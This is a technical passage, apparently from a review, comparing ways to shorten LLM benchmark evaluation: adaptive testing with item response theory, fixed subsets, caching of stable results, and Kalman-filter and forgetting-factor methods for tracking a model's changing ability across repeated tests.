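In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on a secure bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical exam. The adaptive tests used 37 questions on average, 1.3% of the bank, and cut the average time per model from 6.85 hours to 8.4 minutes. In their simulations, adaptive selection needed 58 questions to reach a standard error of 0.316, and random selection needed 89. That reduction of about a third is a fairer measure of the benefit of adaptive selection than the share of the bank left unused, which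 was 98% with adaptive selection and 97% with random selection.

The bank was also too easy for the best models. Its hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The program could not find well-matched items for o1 and needed 73 items, compared with 23 for some weaker models.

Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive tests reproduced the ranking of all 38 models perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error near 0.3. The top two models were only 0.01 apart on the full bank, and several other neighbors were almost as close, so some of them should have swapped places by chance.

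ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, was calibrated on a much larger set of leaderboard results, from 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. It uses a three-parameter statistical model that allows for guessing. After the first item, ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it does not always send the same ones. Each test has 30 to 500 items and, within those limits, stops when it reaches a chosen standard error.

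With that limit set to 0.1, ATLAS needed 41 HellaSwag items, and its ability estimates differed from those of the full 5,600-item bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The two methods differed little on WinoGrande, where the average error was 0.155 with 70 adaptive items and 0.167 with 100 random ones. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, so the adaptive tests' errors on both benchmarks were about twice as large as the limit implied.

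Li and colleagues also used the ability estimates to predict each model's accuracy on the full bank. Tests of 100 random items did about as well as the shorter adaptive tests, with average errors of 4.9 points for random and 4.8 for adaptive on WinoGrande, 2.4 and 2.0 on HellaSwag, and 2.1 and 2.3 on TruthfulQA. If the team only wants to estimate a benchmark score, adaptive selection saves roughly 30 to 60 queries per test.

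Results on safety benchmarks vary more. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six of them in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), with data from 29 to 82 models for each benchmark. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the others and measured how well a small test reproduced the ten models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation at the smallest test size they tried at which the adaptive test reached 0.90. For SafetyBench, it gives the correlation at the size where they stopped looking.

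| Benchmark | Full size | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six adaptively chosen items were enough on AIR-Bench, but 38 random ones gave 0.93. On HarmBench, random selection was as good as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed, although adaptive selection was well ahead with only 19 items, at 0.71 against 0.46. Random selection may have reached 0.90 first because SafetyBench had results from only 29 models. With ten held out, 19 remained to estimate the discriminations of more than 11,000 items, and an adaptive test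 picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination.

Many tasks, such as summarizing and translating, yield a score between 0 and 1 rather than a pass or a fail. Balkır and colleagues kept the Rasch curve for the average score μ and modeled the scores as normally distributed with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the metric is. The most informative item is still the one with an expected score of 0.5. Their program ranks several models at once, testing a model further only while its rank relative to a neighbor is uncertain and giving priority to the cheaper model of the pair.

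They tested this on nine combinations of dataset and metric. In each of five rounds, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked four others at about the cost of 20 items per model. The adaptive method's average rank correlation with the full evaluation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items and 0.71 for a fixed subset of highly discriminating items. The fixed subset did best on four of the nine combinations, as many as the adaptive method. When the adaptive method gave at least 95% confidence that one model was better than another, it was right 99% of the time. But it rated 51% of pairs as tied, compared with 26% in the full evaluation.

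Calibration can take more queries than the adaptive tests save. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for it after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A team that tests one model a week would need 16 months to reach that point, and some of the difficulty estimates might be out of date by then. To calibrate 1,000 items of its own on 100 models, the team would have to send 100,000 queries, which is more than nine years of its query budget. Adaptive testing is therefore most practical where others have already published item-by-item results for many models.

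### When old difficulties no longer fit

In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Item parameter drift is a change in an item's difficulty or discrimination over time. GPT-4's reversal on prime and composite numbers is an extreme example of drift.

Leaked items become easier, and even one can change the estimate substantially in a short adaptive test. If the model in the worked example had seen the third item in training and passed it, the estimate would have been 1.22 instead of 0.62. The next items would have been harder, and failures would have pulled the estimate part of the way back. Zheng and colleagues avoided public questions because of this risk. However, their difficulty estimates came from more than 40,000 medical students, and a question that confuses students may not confuse a language model.

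Some evidence suggests that question difficulties carry over fairly well to newer models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. Under the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The average error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. When they held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family instead, the ability error hardly changed from the random split, and the accuracy error rose by about as much as it had for the later models.

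The accuracy figures are more convincing than the ability estimates because the predicted accuracies were checked against the later models' actual answers. The reference abilities for those models appear to rest on the same old item parameters, so an outdated difficulty could distort the estimates from both the short test and the full bank, and the two would still agree. The experiment used only one dividing date, so it cannot show how quickly the error grows as a calibration ages.

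Balkır and colleagues tested a harder change of population. They calibrated on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models and ranked one model each from the Mixtral, Qwen and Nova families. The adaptive method kept an average correlation of 0.76, while the fixed subset's fell to 0.63. The fixed subset ranked the new models perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but ranked them in nearly reverse order on both TruthfulQA metrics. With only three models to rank, one swap changes the correlation by 0.67, so the averages are rough. Still, they suggest that a subset chosen for high discrimination on old models can fail badly on new ones.

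An item's difficulty can change when it is translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same mathematics questions in 11 languages and the same MMLU questions in seven. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. The average shift was 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU, equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the pass rate.

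Discrimination was much less stable across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages put the items in the same order, the mathematics items scored 0.54 for difficulty and about 0.18 for discrimination. This matters for adaptive tests because Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination. Within each language, Dhar and colleagues also used the more informative half of the MMLU items to rank models left out of the calibration. The rank correlation with the full set was 1.00 when they selected items with the Rasch model, 0.83 with the two-parameter model, 0.69 with the three-parameter model and about 0.70 when they chose half the items at random. With only about 100 calibration models, the simplest item response model may be the safest.

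The study provides little direct evidence about newer models, because the same models answered every translation and only the wording changed. It shows that many items can shift even when their order of difficulty stays broadly similar. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn that item parameters describe the models under study and are not fixed properties of the items.

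### Linking items and recalibration

Each calibration has its own zero point, usually the average ability of the models in it. If this year's models are better than last year's, an unchanged item will look easier in the new calibration. To put both calibrations on one scale, the evaluator needs items or models that appear in both.

Li and colleagues had to solve a version of this problem within a single calibration. Fitting all the HellaSwag items together would have taken too much computation, so they fitted 50 groups of items separately. All the models had answered all the items, so the models could link the groups' scales. The researchers shifted and stretched each scale until the models' abilities had the same average and spread on all of them.

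Calibrations from different years usually involve different models, so the evaluator repeats some items, called linking items, in each calibration. Suppose there are 20 linking items. In the new calibration, 19 have difficulties 0.8 lower than before, and one is 2.0 lower. The simplest explanation is that the new models are 0.8 units more able on average and that the remaining item has leaked or otherwise changed. The evaluator removes that item from the link and adds 0.8 to all the new difficulties to put them back on the old scale. Alternatively, the evaluator can hold the difficulties of the 19 items at their old values and estimate only the other items.

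Linking fails if most of the linking items change together. The Rasch model depends only on the difference θ − b, so 20 items that have each become 0.8 units easier produce the same answers as an AI model that has become 0.8 units more able. To tell these apart, the team needs fresh items that cannot have leaked, placed on the old scale. It can give these items to open-weight models from the original calibration, whose weights can stay exactly the same for years, and estimate the items' difficulties from the models' known abilities.

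A single new version doesn't provide enough data to recalibrate the items, but the team can check whether its answers fit the existing calibration. For instance, it could group the items by age and compare the number of passes in each group with the number predicted from the model's estimated ability. If the prediction is 20 passes out of 40 older items and the model passes 30, the result is more than three standard deviations too high. A leak is then a plausible explanation, and the team should leave those items out until it has tested more models.

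## Reusing earlier results when a system is tested again and again

Adaptive tests usually estimate the difficulty of each question from other models' results. A company that tests its own product every day has a closer source in the results of earlier versions on the same questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares several ways of using such results to shorten the evaluation of an agent in daily use at Meta.

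The agent answers questions about data in ordinary language, using tools to find and analyze the data, and tens of thousands of people use it each month. Its developers keep changing the model, prompts and tools. They check the result on a benchmark of 519 questions written by Meta's analysts, and an automated grader marks each answer pass or fail. A full run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, about eleven a day. They calibrated their methods on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested them on the 287 from the remaining 24.

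Because these were full runs, She and Lin could calculate the pass rate each method would have estimated from only some of the questions. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between that estimate and the full run's pass rate. This error doesn't include the noise in the full run.

### How each method estimates the full score

Random sampling draws some of the questions and reports the share that the agent passes. It makes no use of the record.

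Caching skips questions whose results have been stable. For each question, a program calculates the share of results from the past seven days that differed from the majority. If that share is no higher than a set threshold, the program records the majority result without asking the question. At a threshold of 0, it skips only questions that came out the same way every time. At 0.30, the loosest setting in the study, it also skips questions with up to three exceptions in ten results. A question needs at least five recent results to qualify, and the program rebuilds the list daily.

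A fixed subset is a small set of questions, chosen once, that replaces the whole benchmark in every later run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) popularized the approach for public benchmarks. If models nearly always pass or fail two questions together, running one of them is enough. Polo and colleagues sorted the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU into 100 clusters, kept the question nearest the center of each and weighted it by the size of its cluster. They calibrated on older models and estimated the newest models' accuracy with an average error of just under two points.

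She and Lin used a simpler method to build their best fixed subset. They fitted the Rasch model to the calibration runs, ordered the questions from easiest to hardest, divided the list into groups of nearly equal size, and took the middle question from each. With 100 groups, each chosen question represents five or six neighbors of similar difficulty.

The adaptive tests use the loop from the previous section. One version models the agent as having a single ability and picks questions by Fisher information, and the other models several abilities and uses D-optimality.

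The raw pass rate of an adaptive test isn't an estimate of the benchmark score, so the program has to predict the answers to the questions it didn't ask. It estimates the agent's ability from the answers it has, calculates a pass probability for every other question and computes

estimated score = (passes among the questions asked + sum of the predicted probabilities for the rest) / 519

Suppose the agent passes 80 of 100 questions, and the predicted probabilities for the other 419 add up to 310. The estimate is then 390/519, or 75.1%. It is lower than 80% because the 100 questions were easier than average.

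For fixed subsets, Polo and colleagues blend this prediction with the weighted pass rate on the subset. The weighted pass rate gets a share λ of the total:

λ = b² / (σ²/4k + b²)

Here k is the number of questions asked, σ² is the variance of a single answer and b is the typical error of the predictions on past runs. The 4 comes from a rule of thumb that a representative subset has half the standard deviation of a random one. If b is two points and σ² is 0.16 (its value at an 80% pass rate), λ is 0.5 with 100 questions and 0.8 with 400, so the estimate relies less on prediction as the subset grows. Blending reduced the error for She and Lin's difficulty-based subset only slightly, from 2.71 to 2.65 points with 100 questions and from 1.43 to 1.40 with 200.

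### How accurate the shorter runs were

Caching doesn't use a fixed number of questions, so the table gives its error at the threshold where it queried roughly the same share of the benchmark.

| Questions asked | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities | Caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 | – |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 | – |
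| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 | 7.36 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 4.62 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 2.48 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The adaptive test that modeled several abilities was the most accurate at every size. Random sampling would need between 150 and 200 questions to match its accuracy with 100. When it modeled only one ability, the adaptive test was worse than random sampling at 50 questions or fewer and no better at 75. After 50 questions, 90% of the estimated score consists of predictions, and predictions based on a single ability are poor if, say, a new version is better at finding data but worse at analyzing it.

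With samples of 200 or more questions, the clustering methods that She and Lin adapted from *tinyBenchmarks* did worse than random sampling. Their errors at 200 questions were 2.07 and 2.12 points. She and Lin suggest two reasons. First, successive versions of one agent produce fewer distinct patterns of passes and failures than hundreds of different models do, so there is less to cluster on. Second, random sampling from a small pool is quite accurate because little of the pool remains unseen, and 100 questions are 19% of this benchmark but under 1% of MMLU.

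A broader comparison also favors random sampling. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested subset methods on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for random subsets and 3.65 for *tinyBenchmarks*. When the methods were calibrated on older models and tested on newer ones, the errors were 2.01 for random subsets and 2.27 for *tinyBenchmarks*, and every method that learned from past results did worse than random sampling. However, most of these tests had only five models for calibration, while She and Lin had 287 runs, and the learned methods improved when they had more models.

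Ling and colleagues also explain why a random subset occasionally gives a very poor estimate of models' scores. Models tend to fail the same items, so a subset that is too easy for one is too easy for all of them, and testing more models doesn't average this out. Their method, BestRand, runs five models on a larger pool of items, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This cut the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.47 to 2.92. A team that only wants to compare this week's version with last week's can remove much of the problem by using the same random subset both times, since a subset that is too easy will usually raise the scores of both versions.

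### How caching can hide a regression

Suppose the agent passed a question in seven of its last ten runs. At the loosest threshold, the program counts this as a pass and skips the question. An update then breaks a tool that the question depends on, so the agent would now fail every time, but the program still records a pass. If 30 questions are affected this way, the true score drops by 21 passes on average, or 4.0 points, while the reported score stays the same.

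A stricter threshold makes caching more accurate but doesn't solve this problem. At a threshold of 0, the program skipped 18% of the questions, all of which had identical results throughout the week. A new failure on one the agent had always passed would have been unusually clear evidence of a regression.

Every run in the study asked every question, so new failures soon entered the seven-day record. A team that skipped the cached questions would get no new results for them until the old ones expired and the five-result rule required the program to ask them again. A regression could therefore stay hidden for about a week.

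Old results are also weaker evidence for agents than for ordinary software, where unchanged code usually gives the same result. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that the model's output is only one source of variation in an agent. Tools also read outside data that may have changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs.

Caching was nevertheless good at ranking runs. With 39% of the questions asked, its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.963, compared with 0.957 for random sampling, although its error in the score was more than twice as large. This is probably because its errors raise the scores of most runs in the same way, so their order changes little. For example, a question that the agent passes 70% of the time counts as a full pass, which adds an average of 0.3 extra passes to every run that skips it.

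### Why Meta's developers chose a fixed subset

The developers deployed the difficulty-based fixed subsets, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, even though the adaptive test that measured several abilities was more accurate. Their evaluation system runs many questions in parallel, but in an adaptive test each question depends on the previous answers, so the questions must run in sequence. If the agent took two minutes per question, 200 questions would take almost seven hours, more than twice as long as a full run. With a fixed subset, the developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question, which helps them find what broke.

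She and Lin applied the subset, without recalibrating, to 299 runs of five other agent families with different tools, models and surrounding software. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 on the original agent and lower than the 1.86 from random sampling. The subset beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 sizes they tried.

The results were less consistent within each family. In one family with 51 runs, the 200-question subset estimated scores better than random sampling but ranked the runs worse, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.62 for random sampling. The correlation for all five families together was 0.96, apparently in part because telling different families apart is easier than ranking similar versions of one agent.

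*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined the effect of changing an agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. A new scaffold can change which tasks the agent solves without improving its overall score. On a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models alike, agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the lower figure was very uncertain. A subset of tasks calibrated with one scaffold may therefore represent the benchmark poorly with another.

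She and Lin also tried calibrating on runs from a single day, 14 in all. The 200-question subset then had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as with four weeks of runs. Meta can complete 14 full runs in about a day, but the team with 200 queries a week would need 36 weeks to run a 519-question benchmark 14 times. She and Lin think one day may have been enough because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a calibration stays after a major update.

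They recommend recalibrating after any material change to the model, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also recommend an occasional full run as a check. A full run includes the subset's questions, so the developers can compute both the subset estimate and the true pass rate from the same answers. With a typical error of 1.40 points, a gap of five points would strongly suggest that the subset is out of date.

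All this evidence comes from one organization and one benchmark, and only the fixed subsets were tried on other agents. She and Lin did not release the questions, the results or their code, so others can repeat the methods but cannot check the numbers. They also did not measure how often each method would miss a regression or raise a false alarm. An average error of 1.40 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.75. If the errors in two runs were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a two-point regression would be hard to detect. Asking the same questions both times should cancel some of that error, but the study doesn't show how much.

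### When only the ranking matters

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one agent's run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Across eight agent benchmarks, small subsets of tasks predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the full results but explained only 65% of the variation in scores. For agents added after those used for calibration, the figures were 0.90 and 71%.

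Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved, because Fisher information is highest when the solve rate is near 50%. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, the method ranked agents no better than random subsets of the same size. On CoreBench Hard, where about 14 tasks remained, its rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random subsets. The eighth benchmark had only about four tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

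Dropping the easy tasks has the same weakness as caching, because nobody will notice if a new version fails a task that every earlier version passed. A sudden jump in capability can also make the chosen tasks too easy. Ndzomga therefore keeps full runs for checking drift and large jumps in capability, and advises choosing new tasks if the subset's rank correlation with a full run falls below 0.75.

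### What a code change can show that a model update cannot

Software engineers have a more direct way to avoid rerunning every test. They record which parts of the program each test executes, and after an edit they rerun only the tests that execute an edited part. This is called regression-test selection, and a selection is "safe" if it includes every test that the edit could affect. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (Jones, 2016) reports that safe selection reduced test executions by 97% on an internet name server written in Ada. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) points out that the reduction is smaller when an edit touches many files, because a large share of the tests may then need rerunning.

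Replacing a language model's weights is an extreme case of such an edit. Every answer depends on the weights, so a safe selection would include the whole benchmark. The same is true of a change to a system prompt that goes into every request. After an edit to one tool, the team could rerun only the questions for which the agent had used that tool, unless the edit also changes the tool's description in the prompt. In that case, the agent may start using the tool on other questions.

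*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running an entire frozen set of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes significantly. The set stays small enough to rerun each time because it contains only core tasks and past failures.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that fix reported software bugs, using a few results from the new version to decide what to test next. A single new failure isn't enough to show a regression, because even a better version can fail some cases that the old one passed. An overall score doesn't show which kinds of task got worse. The method therefore divides the tests into groups of related cases that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed.

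After an update, their program runs a few cases from each group on the new version and reads the logs of what the agent did. It checks, for instance, whether the agent edited the same files as the accepted fix and how much it switched between exploring, editing and testing. A statistical model trained on the old version's logs uses these signals to predict the risk of failure, and the program starts further testing with the groups where that risk has risen most. This method found regressed groups earlier than a random order did on every dataset and at every test budget that Muse and colleagues tried. Unlike caching, it gets new evidence from every group after each change, but it needs detailed logs of the agent's actions, which a team that queries someone else's endpoint may not have.

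## Estimating a moving quantity with methods from system identification

Meta's caching rule gave a six-day-old result full weight and an eight-day-old result none. Control engineers have more gradual ways to use old data. These come from system identification, the practice of learning how a system works by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. For example, an engineer might vary a pump's voltage, record the water level in a tank and fit an equation that links the two. Pumps wear and pipes clog, so engineers have developed methods for estimating quantities that change during measurement.

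For an evaluator, the inputs are queries, the outputs are answers and the changing quantity is the model's ability. Suppose the team keeps a separate ability scale for each of ten skills and splits its 200 weekly queries evenly among them. Twenty queries give only a rough estimate of a skill, so the team would like to use answers from earlier weeks too, while allowing for the chance that the provider has changed the model.

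### Inputs that keep exercising every unknown

Engineers ask for persistent excitation, which means that within every stretch of a certain length, the inputs must provide information about every unknown. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, define it with a sum over a window of N + 1 steps, which must satisfy the following condition wherever the window starts:

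αI ≤ Σ φᵢᵀφᵢ ≤ βI

Here φᵢ lists how strongly output i depends on each unknown, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are fixed positive numbers. The sum is an information matrix for the window, like the one for several abilities. The lower limit α rules out inputs that test everything once and then stop. It also requires the window to contain at least as many outputs as unknowns.

One of the paper's examples is a simulated system in which each output is 0.4 times the previous output plus 0.8 times the previous input. If the input is always 1, the output settles at 1.33, and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4 then fit just as well as 0.4 and 0.8. The prediction error shrank to zero, but the estimated coefficients settled on wrong values. The team would have the same problem with the earlier set of 200 queries that all needed both reasoning and instruction-following.

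### Forgetting old runs at a constant rate

A forgetting factor, λ, gives the newest run a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which engineers call the memory horizon. With λ = 0.9, the memory horizon is ten runs. With λ = 1, all runs have equal weight, no matter how old they are.

MathWorks' *Recursive Algorithms for Online Parameter Estimation*, a software manual that follows Lennart Ljung's standard textbook, gives typical values of 0.98 to 0.995 for λ, which correspond to memories of 50 to 200 steps. A machine with fast sensors may take that many steps in a few seconds, but a team that tests once a week needs one to four years. Goel and colleagues add that results are often extremely sensitive to λ, and that engineers usually find a suitable value by trial and error.

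Forgetting makes an estimator converge faster. Johnstone, Johnson and colleagues proved in *Exponential convergence of recursive least squares with exponential forgetting factor* that the error of a least-squares fit with forgetting shrinks exponentially if the inputs are persistently exciting. Without forgetting, the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of observations. Both results assume that the system stays the same. If the unknowns keep changing, the error doesn't go away. For a related algorithm, Cui, Gaudio and Annaswamy (2021) proved that the error settles within a region whose size is proportional to how fast the unknowns change.

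Noise limits how much an evaluator can gain from forgetting old answers. A shorter memory leaves fewer answers to average, and pass-or-fail answers are very noisy. The best memory length therefore depends on how fast the model changes and how many questions each run contains.

### The Kalman filter, with numbers

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, showed how to calculate the weight of new data instead of finding it by trial and error. The simplest version of his filter assumes that the unknown takes a random step w between runs:

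θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The steps average zero and have a variance q. Let P be the variance of the estimate after the last run, and r the variance of an estimate based on the new run alone. The filter then repeats four steps:

1. Before the run, add the step variance: M = P + q.
2. Calculate the weight of the new run: K = M / (M + r).
3. Move the old estimate a share K of the way toward the new run's own estimate.
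4. Reduce the variance: P = (1 − K)M.

Suppose q is 0.04 for each skill. The ability then typically moves by 0.2 between runs, which changes the pass rate on a well-matched question by about five percentage points. Twenty questions with information 0.25 each have a total information of 5, so r is 0.2 and one run alone gives a standard error of 0.45.

| Run | Weight of the new run | Standard error afterwards |
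|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Later runs | 0.36 | 0.27 |

A single run would need about 56 questions to reach a standard error of 0.27, so the discounted history adds as much information as 36 extra questions per skill. Once the weight has settled at 0.36, the filter is equivalent to a forgetting factor of 0.64, which has a memory of 2.8 runs, or 56 questions. History helps much less when each run is large. If the team used all 200 queries on a single skill, the filter would reduce the standard error only from 0.14 to 0.12.

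The team has to guess the step variance, but a moderately wrong guess does limited harm. If the true value were 0.01, a filter set for 0.04 would have a typical error of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the best setting. If the true value were 0.16, the typical error would be 0.39 instead of 0.34, still lower than the 0.45 from one run alone. However, the filter's own estimate of its typical error would be 0.27 in both cases, so a team that underestimates the drift will be too confident.

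### Slow drift rewards memory and sudden updates punish it

If an update lowers one ability by one unit overnight, the filter still gives the new run a weight of 0.36, so on average the estimate reflects only 36% of the drop after one run, 59% after two and 74% after three. The reported standard error stays at 0.27, because P depends on how many questions the team asks and not on the answers. After the first run, the estimate is on average 0.64 too high, which is 2.4 times the reported standard error.

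For the first two runs after this update, an estimate from only the newest 20 questions would be more accurate than the filter's. From the third run on, the filter is more accurate again. If the drop were less than about 0.56 units, the filter would be more accurate from the first run. Using earlier runs therefore improves accuracy during slow drift and after small updates but reduces it just after large ones, and most changes providers make behind an endpoint happen in one step.

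One remedy is to average a fixed number of recent runs and drop everything older. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) notes that a finite window removes old data completely, which exponential forgetting never does. In the example, the average of the last three runs has a standard error of 0.30, slightly worse than the filter's 0.27. But after the update, the average reflects another third of the drop with each run, and all of it after three. MathWorks describes finite windows as typically easier to tune when the unknowns change quickly and by large amounts.

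Another remedy, which engineers call covariance resetting, is to keep the filter but raise its variance after detecting a change. Before the next run, the team sets the variance to a high value, such as the 1 it would use for a model it has never tested. That run gets a weight of 0.83, and the updated estimate has a standard error of 0.41. If the provider announces a new version, the team can reset the variance without waiting for evidence in the answers.

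Unannounced updates are harder to handle because one run of 20 questions is weak evidence. The filter predicts each run's result with a standard deviation of 0.56, so a drop of one unit is only 1.8 standard deviations from the prediction. With ten skills, at least one would deviate that much by chance in about half of all weeks. Resetting after every such deviation would repeatedly raise the standard error from 0.27 to 0.41 when nothing had changed, so the team needs an alarm designed for repeated testing.

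Mohseni and Bernstein (2022), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting Based on the F-Test*, use a gradual form of resetting. Their algorithm compares the variance of recent prediction errors with the long-run variance. If the recent variance is significantly larger, the algorithm discounts older data, and the discount grows as the ratio of the two variances moves further from its expected value. A sensor may supply enough recent errors for this test in a second, but a weekly evaluation would need several weeks, and by then the filter would have already adjusted to most of the drop.

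### Which skill to test again

The first step of the filter also applies to skills that the team hasn't tested. After one week without testing, the variance of an ability estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.11, and after ten weeks it reaches 0.47, a standard error of 0.69. After 25 weeks, the team is roughly as uncertain about the skill as it would be for a new model.

A team that spent its whole budget each week on whichever skill did worst the week before would fail the requirement of persistent excitation. It would learn a lot about that skill but get no new information about the other nine. If an update damaged one of those, the team wouldn't notice, because the rule picks skills by their scores, and the damage wouldn't show in a skill's score until that skill was tested.

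A rule that accounts for drift returns to neglected skills without being told to do so. In the example, one question about a skill untested for ten weeks reduces variance 16 times as much as one question about a skill tested last week. If the filter assumed no drift, the variances would stay equal and the rule would not favor the neglected skill.

The team could also use all 200 queries on a different skill each week, in rotation. The standard error for each skill would be 0.14 right after the skill was tested and rise to 0.62 nine weeks later. Averaged over the cycle, the variance would be almost three times as high as with 20 queries per skill every week, so the even split is better unless switching between skills has a large overhead, as it did for the robots.

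A forgetting factor can inflate the uncertainty too quickly when the team leaves a skill untested, because it multiplies the variance by 1/λ each week, whereas a Kalman filter adds a fixed amount. With λ = 0.64, the standard error after ten untested weeks would be about 2.5, compared with 0.69 for the Kalman filter. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a varied input became constant after 2,500 steps, and an estimator with a forgetting factor of 0.9 then lost all information about one combination of the two unknowns.

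To prevent this, Goel and colleagues propose forgetting only in the directions where new information arrives, so the estimator's uncertainty in all other directions stays the same. This works well for a machine whose properties are fixed but temporarily untested. It would be risky for a language model, because an update can change a skill that no one is testing.

### When queries also do useful work

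So far the team has sent queries only to learn about the model. A company may instead grade the model's answers on real tasks, so that each query also gets some work done. Control engineers call this dual control, which Tse (1974) credits to Alexander Feldbaum in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*. An input affects both how well the system performs now and how much the controller learns for later. Probing can improve later decisions, but too much of it hurts current performance by more than those improvements are worth.

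Tse distinguishes controllers that learn only by accident from those that plan what they will learn. A company that gives a model only the tasks the model already does well learns only by accident. Its results this month will be good, but it won't find out if a new version becomes much better at the other tasks.

Balancing the two aims exactly requires calculating the best action now and at every later step for every possible state of knowledge. Tse explains that this is usually impossible in practice, because a full description of the controller's knowledge has infinitely many dimensions or grows with every observation. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, also calls the optimal solution intractable and describes approximations. Many of these start with a cautious controller and add a term that rewards better estimates. A company could do something similar by sending most tasks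 to the version that looks best and using a small share to learn about the version or kind of task it is least sure about.

### Bias when earlier answers decide the next query

Choosing queries based on past answers can bias an estimate. Suppose the model's true ability is 0 on all ten skills, and the team tests each with 20 questions. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about −0.69 by chance. If the team retests only that skill, the new estimate will average about 0, so the skill will appear to have improved by about 0.69 although nothing has changed.

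The average over all ten skills also becomes biased upward, because the second test corrects an unlucky result while the lucky results go uncorrected. If the team averages the old and new results for the worst skill, the overall average rises by about 0.03, and it rises further if the team keeps retesting whichever skill looks worst. A filter that starts from a sensible prior and uses every answer avoids this error if its response model is correct.

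The error is harder to avoid when a disturbance lasts for several runs. Suppose a server fault lowers the model's results for three weeks, and an adaptive program responds by sending easier questions. The team later uses these answers to update its estimates of the questions' difficulty, assuming that the model's ability stayed constant. The easy questions will seem harder than they are because the program sent them mostly during the fault. Engineers call such data closed-loop data. Choosing a share of the queries at random, regardless of earlier answers, gives the team comparison data without this problem.

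Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, deal with the bias by rewarding inputs that are far from those already tried. They tested four ways of choosing inputs on simulations of a pair of water tanks, an ethylene oxidation plant and a robot arm. For each system they fitted an autoregressive neural network, which predicts from recent inputs and outputs, and a recurrent one, which has an internal memory. A Kalman filter updated the fitted model after every measurement. The table gives the percentage of the variation in new data that the fitted model explained, averaged over 30 repetitions for the autoregressive networks and ten for the recurrent ones.

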